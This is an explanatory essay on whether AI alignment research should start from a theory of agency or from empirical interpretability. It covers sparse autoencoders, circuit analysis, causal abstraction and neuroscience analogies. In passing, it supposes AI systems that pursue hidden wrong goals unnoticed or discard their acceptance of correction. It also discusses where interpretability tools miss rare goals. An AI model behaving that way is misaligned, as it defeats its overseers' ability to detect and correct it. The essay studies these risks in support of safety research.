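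In Yudkowsky's dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a researcher's group is working on how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling the Earth. Solving this would help people understand orbits, even though it seems useless for building a spacecraft. Yudkowsky based the cannonball problem on one that MIRI calls tiling agents, which asks how an agent could build successors that reliably share its aims and pass them on to their own successors, like a repeating pattern of floor tiles. Researchers hoped that studying a very simple case would teach them the concepts they lacked, though nobody expected a solution to be a design for a safe AI.

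Wentworth makes a similar point with gliders in the 2021 plan. Engineers can keep increasing a glider's range, but no reasonable amount of improvement will get it to the Moon. Researchers first have to know which measurements would show that they are getting closer to their goal.

In MIRI's 2018 update, Soares gives an example of the missing concepts. The chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo seem safe, even with implausibly large amounts of computing power, because they reason only about a board. Some of the dangers seem to begin when a system reasons about the real world. A hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest is reasoning about the real world, despite being wrong about what it contains, and a chess program isn't, but Soares couldn't say what makes the difference. An interpretability researcher who wants to know whether a language model has a model of the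 world would have to answer much the same question.

He also pointed out that people can build powerful AI without answering it. Evolution had no model of what it was doing, yet it produced brains that optimise for things of their own. The rocket analogy doesn't capture this possibility. In Yudkowsky's story, engineers who don't understand trajectories miss the Moon, and they can learn from the failure because everyone can see it. An AI developer who doesn't understand goals might get a system that works extremely well but aims at the wrong thing, and this might go unnoticed until it was too late to correct. This difference makes theory more urgent than the analogy suggests, but it also means that the analogy alone can't establish the urgency.

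The history behind the rocket analogy doesn't entirely support putting theory first, either. The analogy supports having a theory before the launch, but that theory came after centuries of observing the sky. Newton built his mechanics partly on Kepler's laws, which were based on Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets. In *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that scientific theories in general need a huge base of evidence and constant contact with practice. He proposes deliberately creating the things theorists worry about, such as deception or a learned inner optimiser, in existing models and studying them there.

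MIRI's record is mixed. Soares counts logical induction among its successes. This is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. But he also wrote that the progress he cared about had to be judged mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations. This leaves outsiders with little way to tell whether researchers have become less confused or only feel that they have. Wentworth thinks MIRI mostly asked the wrong questions, because it wanted to design an AI with provable guarantees more than it wanted to understand agents in general. For example, it studied tiling agents as formal systems that prove things about their successors. That would be an odd way to describe bacteria reproducing, and Wentworth would prefer a model of copying that he could check against evolution. In 2026, the agent-foundations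 researcher Cole Wyeth noted that MIRI was now focused on education and communication.

### Can anyone do this from an armchair?

In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Alex Altair argues for working without experiments. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and building one to study it would be far too dangerous. Existing models, he says, don't show the phenomenon he is trying to explain. He instead reads mathematics books and tries to prove theorems. When people ask which experiments he plans to run, as they often do, it feels to him as if they had asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype.

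He also thinks his problem reverses the usual order of science. Physicists observe something and look for the laws behind it, whereas AI researchers already know the laws (the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms) and need to work out their consequences. On this view, researchers have enough information about agents but don't yet understand it.

Altair's model is Alan Turing. In 1936 Turing defined computation using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. His results apply to any computer, whatever its parts are made of, and Altair doubts that Turing ever got stuck on a problem that an experiment then solved. Altair concedes that Archimedes probably couldn't have produced the theory, because nothing in his life would have suggested a computing machine to him. But Altair thinks that people in Charles Babbage's time could have, a century before electronic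 computers, and that people today have at least as much experience of agents as Turing had of computing.

Two commenters questioned Altair's statement that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. gjm had the impression that Turing's practical work on computers grew out of his theory. dsj recalled from a biography that Turing designed the theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide whether any given statement is provable. Altair said that he wasn't very confident of his version. The correction doesn't affect his claim that Turing worked without experiments, but it does weaken the comparison with agency. Turing had a definite problem, and could see whether his definition was precise enough to solve it. He could also check it against Alonzo Church's definition of computation,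 which was completely different but turned out to cover exactly the same functions. People who define agency have no comparable reason to think that they have found the right definition.

An anonymous commenter replied that Altair's examples suffer from a selection effect. People love to retell stories of elegant mathematics that later turned out to describe the world, but they never hear about the far larger amount that didn't. Computation may be an unusually lucky case. Many other concepts make intuitive sense, yet everyone who has tried to formalise them has failed, and Altair can't know in advance whether agency is one of them.

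Another commenter, aysja, answered with a list of concepts that people had reached largely by thinking, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, information theory, and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal, a solid whose parts don't simply repeat. Aysja added that most experiments fail too, and that a few great successes can justify an approach that usually fails. The anonymous commenter replied that the ideas on the list had succeeded because scientists checked such ideas against experiments and threw out the ones that failed.

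The list is good evidence that thinking can produce the right concept, but in several of its cases people needed observations to learn that the concept was right. Schrödinger could arrive at the idea of an aperiodic crystal by reasoning, but biologists had to examine DNA to find out that he was broadly right. These cases count against the claim that researchers need a theory to recognise a goal, because people needed observation to recognise that a theory was good.

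The anonymous commenter also objected that plenty of agents are available for testing. Humans are generally intelligent and pursue goals some of the time, and current AI models are cheap to experiment on. The commenter argued that if a theory of agency can't explain anything about either, no one has reason to trust it about the first really dangerous system.

In reply, Altair said that people had taken him too literally. By "experiments" he meant things like training a network, and he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. He has nothing to test because he doesn't have a theory yet. He had been working on one for a little over three years and wouldn't be surprised to need a few more. But he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and his research agenda includes the question of how to tell whether a machine-learning system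 contains an optimiser or an agent. He had also said in the original post that researchers who ask other questions, such as how to interpret existing models, can usefully experiment on them. His argument for working without experiments is therefore a defence of his own method, and it doesn't give interpretability researchers a reason to stop their work until he has a theory.

Nate Showell was not persuaded. He compared agent foundations to string theory, in which physicists study conditions so extreme that nobody can test their ideas, and he asked to see the predictions. One researcher in the thread replied that he had expected language models to be reasonably good, without further training, at predicting sequences generated by a theoretical ideal of random programs, and that experiments had since confirmed this. This is a real success, but it concerns how well models predict sequences rather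 than whether they have goals.

Mateusz Bagiński suggested that a theory of agents might resemble the study of complex systems, where people can prove some neat things but have to learn the rest by observation and simulation. His example was Kleiber's law. Across species, an animal's energy use rises roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass, so an animal 16 times as heavy uses only about 8 times as much energy. Biologists first found this pattern in measurements, and Geoffrey West and colleagues later explained it by deriving it from the structure of the networks that carry resources around the body.

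### Is there an exact definition to find?

Perhaps "goal" is a word like "chair", which people use easily even though nobody can define it exactly. Cole Wyeth takes something like this view of agency in *We are confused about agency* (2026), a post named after a common saying in his field. He compares agency to life, because living things share some principles, such as evolution by natural selection, but work through a huge variety of mechanisms, and biologists manage well enough without an exact definition of "alive". He gives a probability of about 65 per cent that the saying is simply wrong. He argues that statistics, economics, decision theory and computer science already offer many powerful concepts for describing agents, and that researchers would do better to name the particular confusions that matter for safety, such as what it would mean for a powerful system to reliably accept correction.

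In the discussion that followed, someone posted a list of possible agents and asked which qualified. One participant counted a nematode worm, a dog, Amazon the company and a rocket steered by a simple tracking algorithm as agents, but not evolution. He said a thermostat was a very weak agent or not one at all, and that it was sometimes useful to think of the United Kingdom as an agent. He was happy with these answers because he thought of agents as a loose cluster of things that learn, plan and steer towards narrow targets. He preferred to discuss which of these properties a particular system has.

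This objection seriously weakens the hope for a criterion that sorts everything into agents and non-agents. It weakens Wentworth's argument less, since his inequality allows a definition to be slightly wrong everywhere as long as it isn't badly wrong anywhere that matters. A definition of "goal" could be vague about thermostats and still be reliable for powerful AI systems. But somebody would have to show that it was reliable, and because of Goodhart's problem, observing a loose cluster of properties in today's agents wouldn't show that.

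Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks that Wyeth misunderstood the saying. He thinks the study of agency does have a paradigm, expected utility maximisation. An ideal agent gives each outcome o a utility U(o) and chooses the action a with the highest value of Σ P(o|a)U(o), the average utility weighted by how likely each outcome is given that action. Ngo thinks this theory has enough anomalies and limitations to suggest that a much better one remains to be found. Physicists before Einstein also had equations that used space and time to make accurate predictions, but they would have been wrong to conclude from this that they understood space and time.

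Wyeth replied that expected utility works well for ideal agents, and that he saw no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited time and computing power. Another commenter pointed out that any full theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal ones as the limits are relaxed. Wyeth agreed that a clean theory would have to do this, but the requirement doesn't show that a clean theory exists. A researcher who trusts expected utility will search a network for something that assigns values to outcomes, but if Ngo is right, the network could pursue a goal without containing such a thing.

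Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher, gave a reason to doubt that people can tell how confused they are. Biologists in 1900 knew about evolution and much else, but they knew nothing about the networks through which genes regulate one another, so they could hardly have listed those networks among the things they didn't understand. He also argued that researchers can't safely study one aspect of a mind, such as whether it accepts correction, apart from the rest, because a mind that can change itself may discard that aspect. To know which aspects will last, they would need to understand minds in general. If he is right, an interpretability team could correctly identify a system's goal and still not know whether the system would keep it.

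### Does "empirical grounding" mean anything?

Many people who hear both sides conclude that agent foundations is worth doing but needs more empirical grounding. In *Bunk in AF* (2026), the pseudonymous Fernand0 says he thinks this compromise is meaningless. He imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who agree that agent foundations contains a lot of bunk and that some of it would be more valuable with more contact with experiment, but neither wants to make the field itself more empirical. Alice thinks a non-empirical theory of agency is possible, as it was for computability. She considers the bunk normal for a young field and thinks the parts that would benefit from experiments don't belong to it. Bob thinks there is no such field and wants to turn the useful parts into ordinary empirical research.

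Fernand0 is right that the two can agree on the words for incompatible reasons, but his dichotomy leaves out Wentworth's position. Wentworth says the decisive test of a True Name is to show, both empirically and mathematically, that whatever fits the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. Even if the mathematical half needs no experiments, the empirical half does, because a theorem can't establish whether a definition picks out what people meant by "goal". Alice could call this empirical work an application of the theory rather than part of it, but the distinction makes little difference to an interpretability researcher with a trained network to examine.

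In another post, *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026), Fernand0 asks whether anyone could prove that the search for a general theory of agency must fail. Immanuel Kant tried to list every possible concept of God and show that none had enough content to support a proof of God's existence, and Fernand0 would like to do something similar for agency. Turing could prove so much about computation because the concept keeps plenty of content even when people ignore everything about physical computers. But once people strip away what is particular to bacteria, humans and neural networks, the concept of agency may have too little content left to prove anything useful for AI safety.

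He doesn't have such a proof, and says the post is in the middle of a major revision. If he or anyone else found a proof, theory-first researchers could still look for theories of particular kinds of agent, including trained neural networks. But such a theory would depend on facts about what training produces, and researchers would have to look inside networks to get many of those facts.

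## What theory is already built into the tools of observation?

Many philosophers of science doubt that people can look at something without already having a theory about it. If they can't, they can't follow the empiricist advice to look first and theorise later.

In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson imagined Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching a sunrise together. Tycho, who thinks the sun circles the Earth, sees the sun climb, while Kepler, who thinks the Earth turns, sees the horizon drop away from a stationary sun. Hanson concluded that observation is "theory-laden", meaning that what people see depends partly on what they already believe. Thomas Kuhn made the idea famous four years later, partly by discussing an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people playing cards. A few cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades, and people confidently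 named them as ordinary cards. Given longer looks, though, most people noticed that something was wrong and eventually worked out what it was, despite their expectations.

Scientists also experiment when they have very little theory to go on. *Entering New Fields* (1997), by Friedrich Steinle, describes experiments that no specific theory drives, typically from periods when scientists lacked even a set of concepts for the phenomenon. In the 1730s, for example, Charles Dufay electrified every material he could and found that the objects fell into two groups. Objects repelled others in their own group and attracted those in the other. He had no theory that predicted two kinds of electricity. Also in 1997, Richard Burian described similar work by the biochemist Jean Brachet, who stained cells to locate their nucleic acids. Brachet noticed that cells making a lot of protein were rich in RNA,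 well before anyone knew how RNA helps to make protein.

Brachet did need some theory to interpret the coloured patches, because he had to know which molecules his dyes stuck to. But this was a theory of his instrument, and he could do without a theory of what RNA does. Interpretability researchers likewise need reasons to think that their tools reflect what is in a network. It doesn't follow that they need a theory of what a goal is, as the theory-first position claims. But the two kinds of theory are harder to separate in interpretability than in Brachet's laboratory, because some of the field's main tools work only if networks represent things in a particular way.

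### Inside a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its input x is the list of activations at one place in the larger model as it processes one word. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f₁ to fₙ, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b

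Each d is a direction in the space of activations, the n directions together are the dictionary, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder, the dictionary and the constant to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, and researchers choose its weight, λ. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths, setting the others to zero. Both methods produce a dictionary of features and, for each word, a short list of the active ones. Researchers then name a feature after reading the passages that activate it. Neither term in L measures whether a feature means something to people or whether the larger model uses it.

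The decoder's formula assumes that features are directions and that their contributions add up, which isn't true of every network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol's identity as a direction and its place in the sequence as an order of magnitude, so a single direction can hold several facts. Geiger and his co-authors knew of no case where someone had found a variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, so the assumption may be a good one for the models people care about most.

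The penalty on active features assumes that only a few are active at once. That's plausible for topics, since most sentences have nothing to do with rabbits or Texas, but less plausible for a goal, which might influence everything a system does. A feature active on every word would be penalized every time, and if its strength never varied, training could fold it into the constant b, which isn't penalized. The feature would then be missing from the dictionary.

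Researchers also have to choose n, the size of the dictionary. Suppose that texts about beagles produce the activations (0.8, 0.6, 0), texts about poodles produce (0.8, −0.6, 0), and texts about cars produce (0, 0, 1). All three are equally common, only one feature may be active at a time, and b is zero. If the dictionary has room for two features, the best two are "car", (0, 0, 1), and "dog", (1, 0, 0). They reconstruct cars perfectly and both breeds as (0.8, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.36 each. With room for three, the best features are "beagle", "poodle" and "car", which leave no error, and the "dog" feature disappears even though the network is the same.

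If two features may be active, 0.8 of "dog" plus 0.6 of a feature (0, 1, 0) meaning "beagle rather than poodle" also describes a beagle text perfectly. Many people would find this description more natural. But its strengths add up to 1.4, while the single "beagle" feature has a strength of 1, so the penalty on total strength favours "beagle".

Real dictionaries behave in similar ways. When a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones, researchers call it feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a related problem. If a dictionary has one feature for words starting with L and another for the word "lion", the general feature may fail to activate on "lion". A researcher who trusted the general feature's name would then be wrong about when it activates.

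None of these assumptions is about agency, so researchers' need for them is not evidence that a theory of agency must come first. But they affect what researchers can find, so an empiricist should want to test them.

### Training it twice

One test is to train the same tool twice. Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Since features come out in no particular order, an algorithm matched the features of one autoencoder with those of the other so that the paired directions were as similar as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner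 when they compared encoders and when they compared decoders, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. On a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia and found that about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

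Some of the features that failed to recur were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it picked out the texts that activated the feature. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of just 0.10. So a feature can make sense to people and still depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to divide up activations in a useful way, but shouldn't treat its dictionary as a complete list of the features the model uses.

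Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that much better agreement is possible. Their TopK autoencoders scored 0.80 for consistency on a language model's activations. That score is the average similarity of the paired features, whereas Paulo and Belrose reported the share of features above a similarity cut-off, so the results conflict less than they appear to. The two papers still disagree about which design is best, since Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those trained with a sparsity penalty.

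Song and colleagues also tested autoencoders on data whose features they knew. They invented 16 features in an eight-dimensional space and combined up to three at a time to make 50,000 data points. The TopK autoencoder recovered the features with a score of 0.97, against 0.63 for one trained with a sparsity penalty. This success has a mathematical basis. If different combinations of k features always produce different activations, and the data are varied enough, only one dictionary can fit perfectly, apart from the order and scale of its features. But Song and colleagues had given the autoencoder the correct dictionary size and the correct k. Nobody knows the correct values for a language model, or whether correct values exist.

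Even if every run produced the same dictionary, the runs could still differ in which features are active. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild the activations equally well while using different features for the same input. For example, a dictionary containing "dog", "beagle" and "beagle rather than poodle" would allow two perfect descriptions of every beagle text. They changed the autoencoder's design to make such ambiguity less common, and their version was more stable and had a lower reconstruction error. They point out that two runs with very different results can't both have found the true features. Agreement between runs proves much less, because two runs with the same built-in assumptions can be wrong in the same way.

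The most detailed study of the problem is somewhat encouraging for empiricists. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and measured how often each feature reappeared. Many appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few in between. Removing unstable features worsened the model's next-word predictions far less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation.

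Together, the unstable features also occupied roughly the same region of the activation space in every run. The autoencoders seemed to find the same region but divide it into different features. This suggests that researchers could trust the region even when they can't trust any single feature in it.

Average accuracy at predicting the next word is a poor measure for someone looking for a hidden goal, because a goal that affected one conversation in a million would barely change the average. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of words on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so the tool may be least reliable for rare things.

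### Eighty-five circuits for one task

Researchers who describe circuits have a similar problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the field's own standards. They trained a small network to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to check exhaustively.

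A network could compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is true and that the inputs aren't both true. Or it could check for "A without B", then for "B without A", and output true if either holds. Both methods always give the same answers, but their intermediate steps differ, so it seems reasonable to ask which one the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues first tried every possible part of the network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation consistent with its inputs and outputs. They found 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that might hold each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 places that passed the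 standard test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

When Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other small networks, none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as they widened the layers from two neurons to five. But the number fell when they trained a network on several logical tasks at once, at least up to four. A large language model uses the same weights for a vast number of tasks, so it might have far fewer equally good explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may be unusual in this respect, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show that it does. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

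They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and this doesn't stop them from building bridges. If several explanations of a network work equally well for predicting and controlling it, perhaps researchers can use whichever is convenient. That seems right for XOR, which has only four possible inputs. But it's wrong for the mouse, because a cheese explanation and a corner explanation could fit every maze tried so far and still predict different behavior in new ones.

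Researchers looking for a circuit also have to decide first what counts as one task. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the usual procedure returns one circuit per task and so assumes that the model handles every example the same way. Circuits for different versions of the same task can share few connections, and a circuit found on one version may do badly on another. Describing a network in terms of circuits is also a choice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers in the 1990s described some networks as machines that move between a finite number of states.

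### Fitting any algorithm to any network

An intervention seems to be better evidence than a resemblance. Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network computes an intermediate quantity in a hypothesized algorithm. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the part of the activations that supposedly holds the quantity from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Since the quantity may not line up with particular neurons, they first use a reversible map, usually just a rotation, to rewrite the activations in new coordinates, and then swap one or more of those coordinates.

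Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be made to look as if it implements any algorithm for that task, provided there are no restrictions on the map. The main assumptions are that different inputs never produce identical activations, that some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output, and that the network is big enough for the algorithm to fit.

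Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. The task was to finish sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, where the right answer is "Juana". With a sufficiently flexible map, language models with random weights passed the swapping test 100 per cent of the time. A model with random weights has learned nothing about the task, so the map must have learned it. Rotations came close to a perfect score only on a fully trained model. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on names that weren't in its training data, it failed.

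Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem decades ago, arguing that if any mapping is allowed, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the new theorem is a stronger version of that argument. They are willing to say that the network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets people control the network's output. But they deny that every such mapping gives a good explanation. Suppose a child can look at two shapes and two faces and tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If she has learned the general method, she should also succeed with two shapes and two arrows. Geiger and colleagues think that a good account of a network should likewise predict what it does with new kinds of input, and that a contrived map is unlikely to do so.

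Their answer gives empiricists a test that doesn't require a theory of agency. It also explains why restricting researchers to simple maps may help, since a simple map has less capacity to learn the task on its own. But simple maps can also mislead, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how with an example from grammar.

Suppose that one activation, a, records whether the subject of a sentence is a man (−1) or a woman (+1), and that the model never uses it. Another activation, b, controls the verb, which is plural if b is above 0.5 and singular otherwise. In "the man is" and "the woman is", b is 0. Now rewrite the activations as u = a + b and v = a − b, which is a rotation apart from a change of scale. The man's sentence has u = −1 and v = −1. Replace its u with the woman's, which is 1, and convert back:

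a = (u + v)/2 = 0

b = (u − v)/2 = 1

The verb becomes plural because the map has connected an activation that carries information to an unrelated one that controls the output. The experiment only seems to show that the model uses plural verbs for women.

Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in a case where the result could easily have misled people. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and one hypothesis, from a benchmark, was that it carries the one, as schoolchildren do. Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers found a "carry" feature. Swapping in its value from a sum with no carry could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as would happen if the model carried the one. Swaps also worked on sums that they hadn't used to train the map. But when they deleted the two dimensions that contained the feature, accuracy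 fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this isn't conclusive, but it strongly suggests that the model wasn't using the feature to add.

A mouse that seeks the corner could produce the same illusion. If its network records where the cheese is without using this information, and has other activations that steer it left or right, a map could connect the two. Swapping cheese positions would then change the mouse's path, and researchers might conclude that they had found its goal. This possibility is the best support in these experiments for the claim that researchers need a theory to recognise a goal. Yet another experiment exposed the false carry feature, and it needed no theory beyond the idea that removing a part the model relies on should impair its performance.

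### Letting behaviour guide the choice

If the tools allow many ways of dividing up a network, researchers need some other reason to prefer one. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, suggest relying more on behaviour. Philosophers who study explanation in biology have found that the search for a mechanism usually starts with a careful description of what the mechanism is supposed to produce, although interpretability researchers often contrast their work with studies of a model's outward behaviour. Odd cases and patterns of error are especially useful, because different algorithms tend to fail in different places. For example, if a model made most of its mistakes on sums that involve carrying, that would be a reason to look for a carry feature.

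They also question whether a network has one true set of parts. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a basic event or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane, and neither description is more real than the other. On this view, feature splitting may be no more worrying than biologists studying both organs and cells. The right division depends on the researchers' goal, such as controlling a model's output or detecting deception.

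This conflicts less than it seems to with Wentworth's slogan, "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". Williams and colleagues still want parts that support prediction and intervention, and a network's structure determines which parts do. Similarly, biologists can choose to study organs or cells, but they would learn very little by treating the left half of every cell as a unit.

Their advice works best when there is some behaviour to explain. Researchers who have watched the mouse run past the cheese know what they are looking for, and can judge a proposed set of parts by whether it accounts for what they saw. If a model has a goal it hasn't yet acted on, researchers have no such behaviour to start from.

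## What has neuroscience learned from the same argument?

Williams and colleagues took their advice about behaviour from the study of living things, where the dispute is much older. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether to start with what a brain does or with its parts.

David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, gave the argument the terms most people still use. In *Vision* (1982), he proposed three levels at which to explain any system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the levels with a cash register.

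1. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. A cash register adds prices, because the customer has to pay the total.
2. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its information and what steps it follows. The register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first and carry when a sum reaches ten, or it might work in binary.
3. The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as gears or silicon.

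Many procedures can add numbers, and many devices can carry out each one. Someone who knows that a machine adds can list a few procedures and check which of them fits the gears, but would have far more possibilities to consider if they knew only the gears. Marr therefore thought that scientists should let the top level guide their study of the others. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons "just cannot be done," and compared it to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers.

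Other neuroscientists hoped to work upwards, by making a connectome, a map of every neuron in a nervous system and every connection between them. John White and colleagues published the first in 1986, for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons and ten thousand connections. It has been very useful to biologists, but it didn't explain how the worm behaves. Three decades later, *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) still called the field's understanding of how the worm's structure produces its behaviour "frustratingly incomplete".

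### An owl in the dark

Krakauer and colleagues argue that scientists should usually study the behaviour first, propose a procedure that could produce it, and only then look for that procedure in the brain. Their best example is how a barn owl finds a mouse it can't see.

A sound from the owl's right reaches its right ear slightly before its left. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for a brain to use this difference. Suppose that nerve fibres of various lengths carry signals from the two ears to a row of cells, and that each cell fires most when both signals arrive together. If the sound reaches the ears at times t_L and t_R, and the fibres to a particular cell add delays δ_L and δ_R, the signals coincide when

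t_L + δ_L = t_R + δ_R

If a sound reaches the right ear 100 microseconds before the left, the most active cell will be the one whose fibre from the right ear takes 100 microseconds longer to deliver its signal than its fibre from the left. The brain can therefore determine the sound's direction from which cell is most active.

Researchers later found delay lines and coincidence detectors of this kind in barn owls. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone discovering this mechanism by recording and staining cells without the theory. But gerbils, which also have to locate sounds in the dark, use a different procedure. Jeffress had correctly described the problem both animals face, but researchers had to observe their brains to learn that only the owl solves it the way he proposed.

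Another of their examples comes closer to the search for goals. People with Parkinson's disease move slowly, and doctors knew that the disease kills cells that produce dopamine. This explains what triggers the slowness, but not why losing dopamine makes people slow. In 2007 Pietro Mazzoni, Anna Hristova and John Krakauer published experiments suggesting that patients could move faster without losing accuracy. The patients seemed to weigh effort against accuracy differently from other people and, without being aware of it, to be less motivated to move fast. Other researchers then looked for something similar in mice and found cells deep in the brain whose activity tracked how vigorously a mouse moved. Suppressing those cells made the mouse move less vigorously. Scientists had inferred from a system's behaviour what it was trying to minimise, and then knew what to look for inside. Their theory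 was about reaching movements, though, and they didn't need a general account of what it is to want something.

Krakauer told Jim Rutt, in *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, that neuroscience has few good examples of someone studying the tissue first and working out the procedure from it.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

The worm is a poor test of whether complete information would be enough, and a computer chip is a better one, because the worm's map is incomplete. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is, and worm neurons also influence one another through chemicals that spread outside the connections.

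In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s, as if it were a brain. A nearly identical chip powered an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the silicon, reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections, and built a simulation accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor at every moment, without noise, and interfere with any of them. As the chip's behaviour, they studied the first ten seconds of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, with nobody playing.

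Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to the correct description of how a microprocessor works, which computer science students learn as undergraduates. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and repeats. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip.

First they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the game still drew its opening picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. The remaining 186 were each necessary for only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add, which one game happened to need while starting up, but a careless researcher could have concluded that some of them were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

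Next, Jonas and Kording compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to particular levels of brightness, much as neurons in the visual system are. But Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they showed as examples had no direct role in setting the brightness.

Other methods gave results that resembled findings in neuroscience. The average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like brain waves, but these were side effects of the computation. To infer which regions influenced others, the researchers tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. This test found some real connections and missed others. The researchers also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew.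 Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of how the chip works, but nobody could use them to infer the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions.

Jonas and Kording thought better theory was the most obvious thing that would have helped them. If they had known that chips contain adders, they could have searched for adders. Altair makes a similar case for agency. He proposes that an agent has a world model, a planner and values, so anyone who accepts his list knows which parts to look for.

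They also wanted cleaner experiments. If they had had the chip run only addition instructions, disabling transistors would have told them much more. Krakauer and colleagues make a stronger criticism. They don't count ten seconds of a game starting up as behaviour, and they doubt that better analysis of such data would have helped. They say an engineer who wanted to copy the console would first study how the game plays, including how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip produces it.

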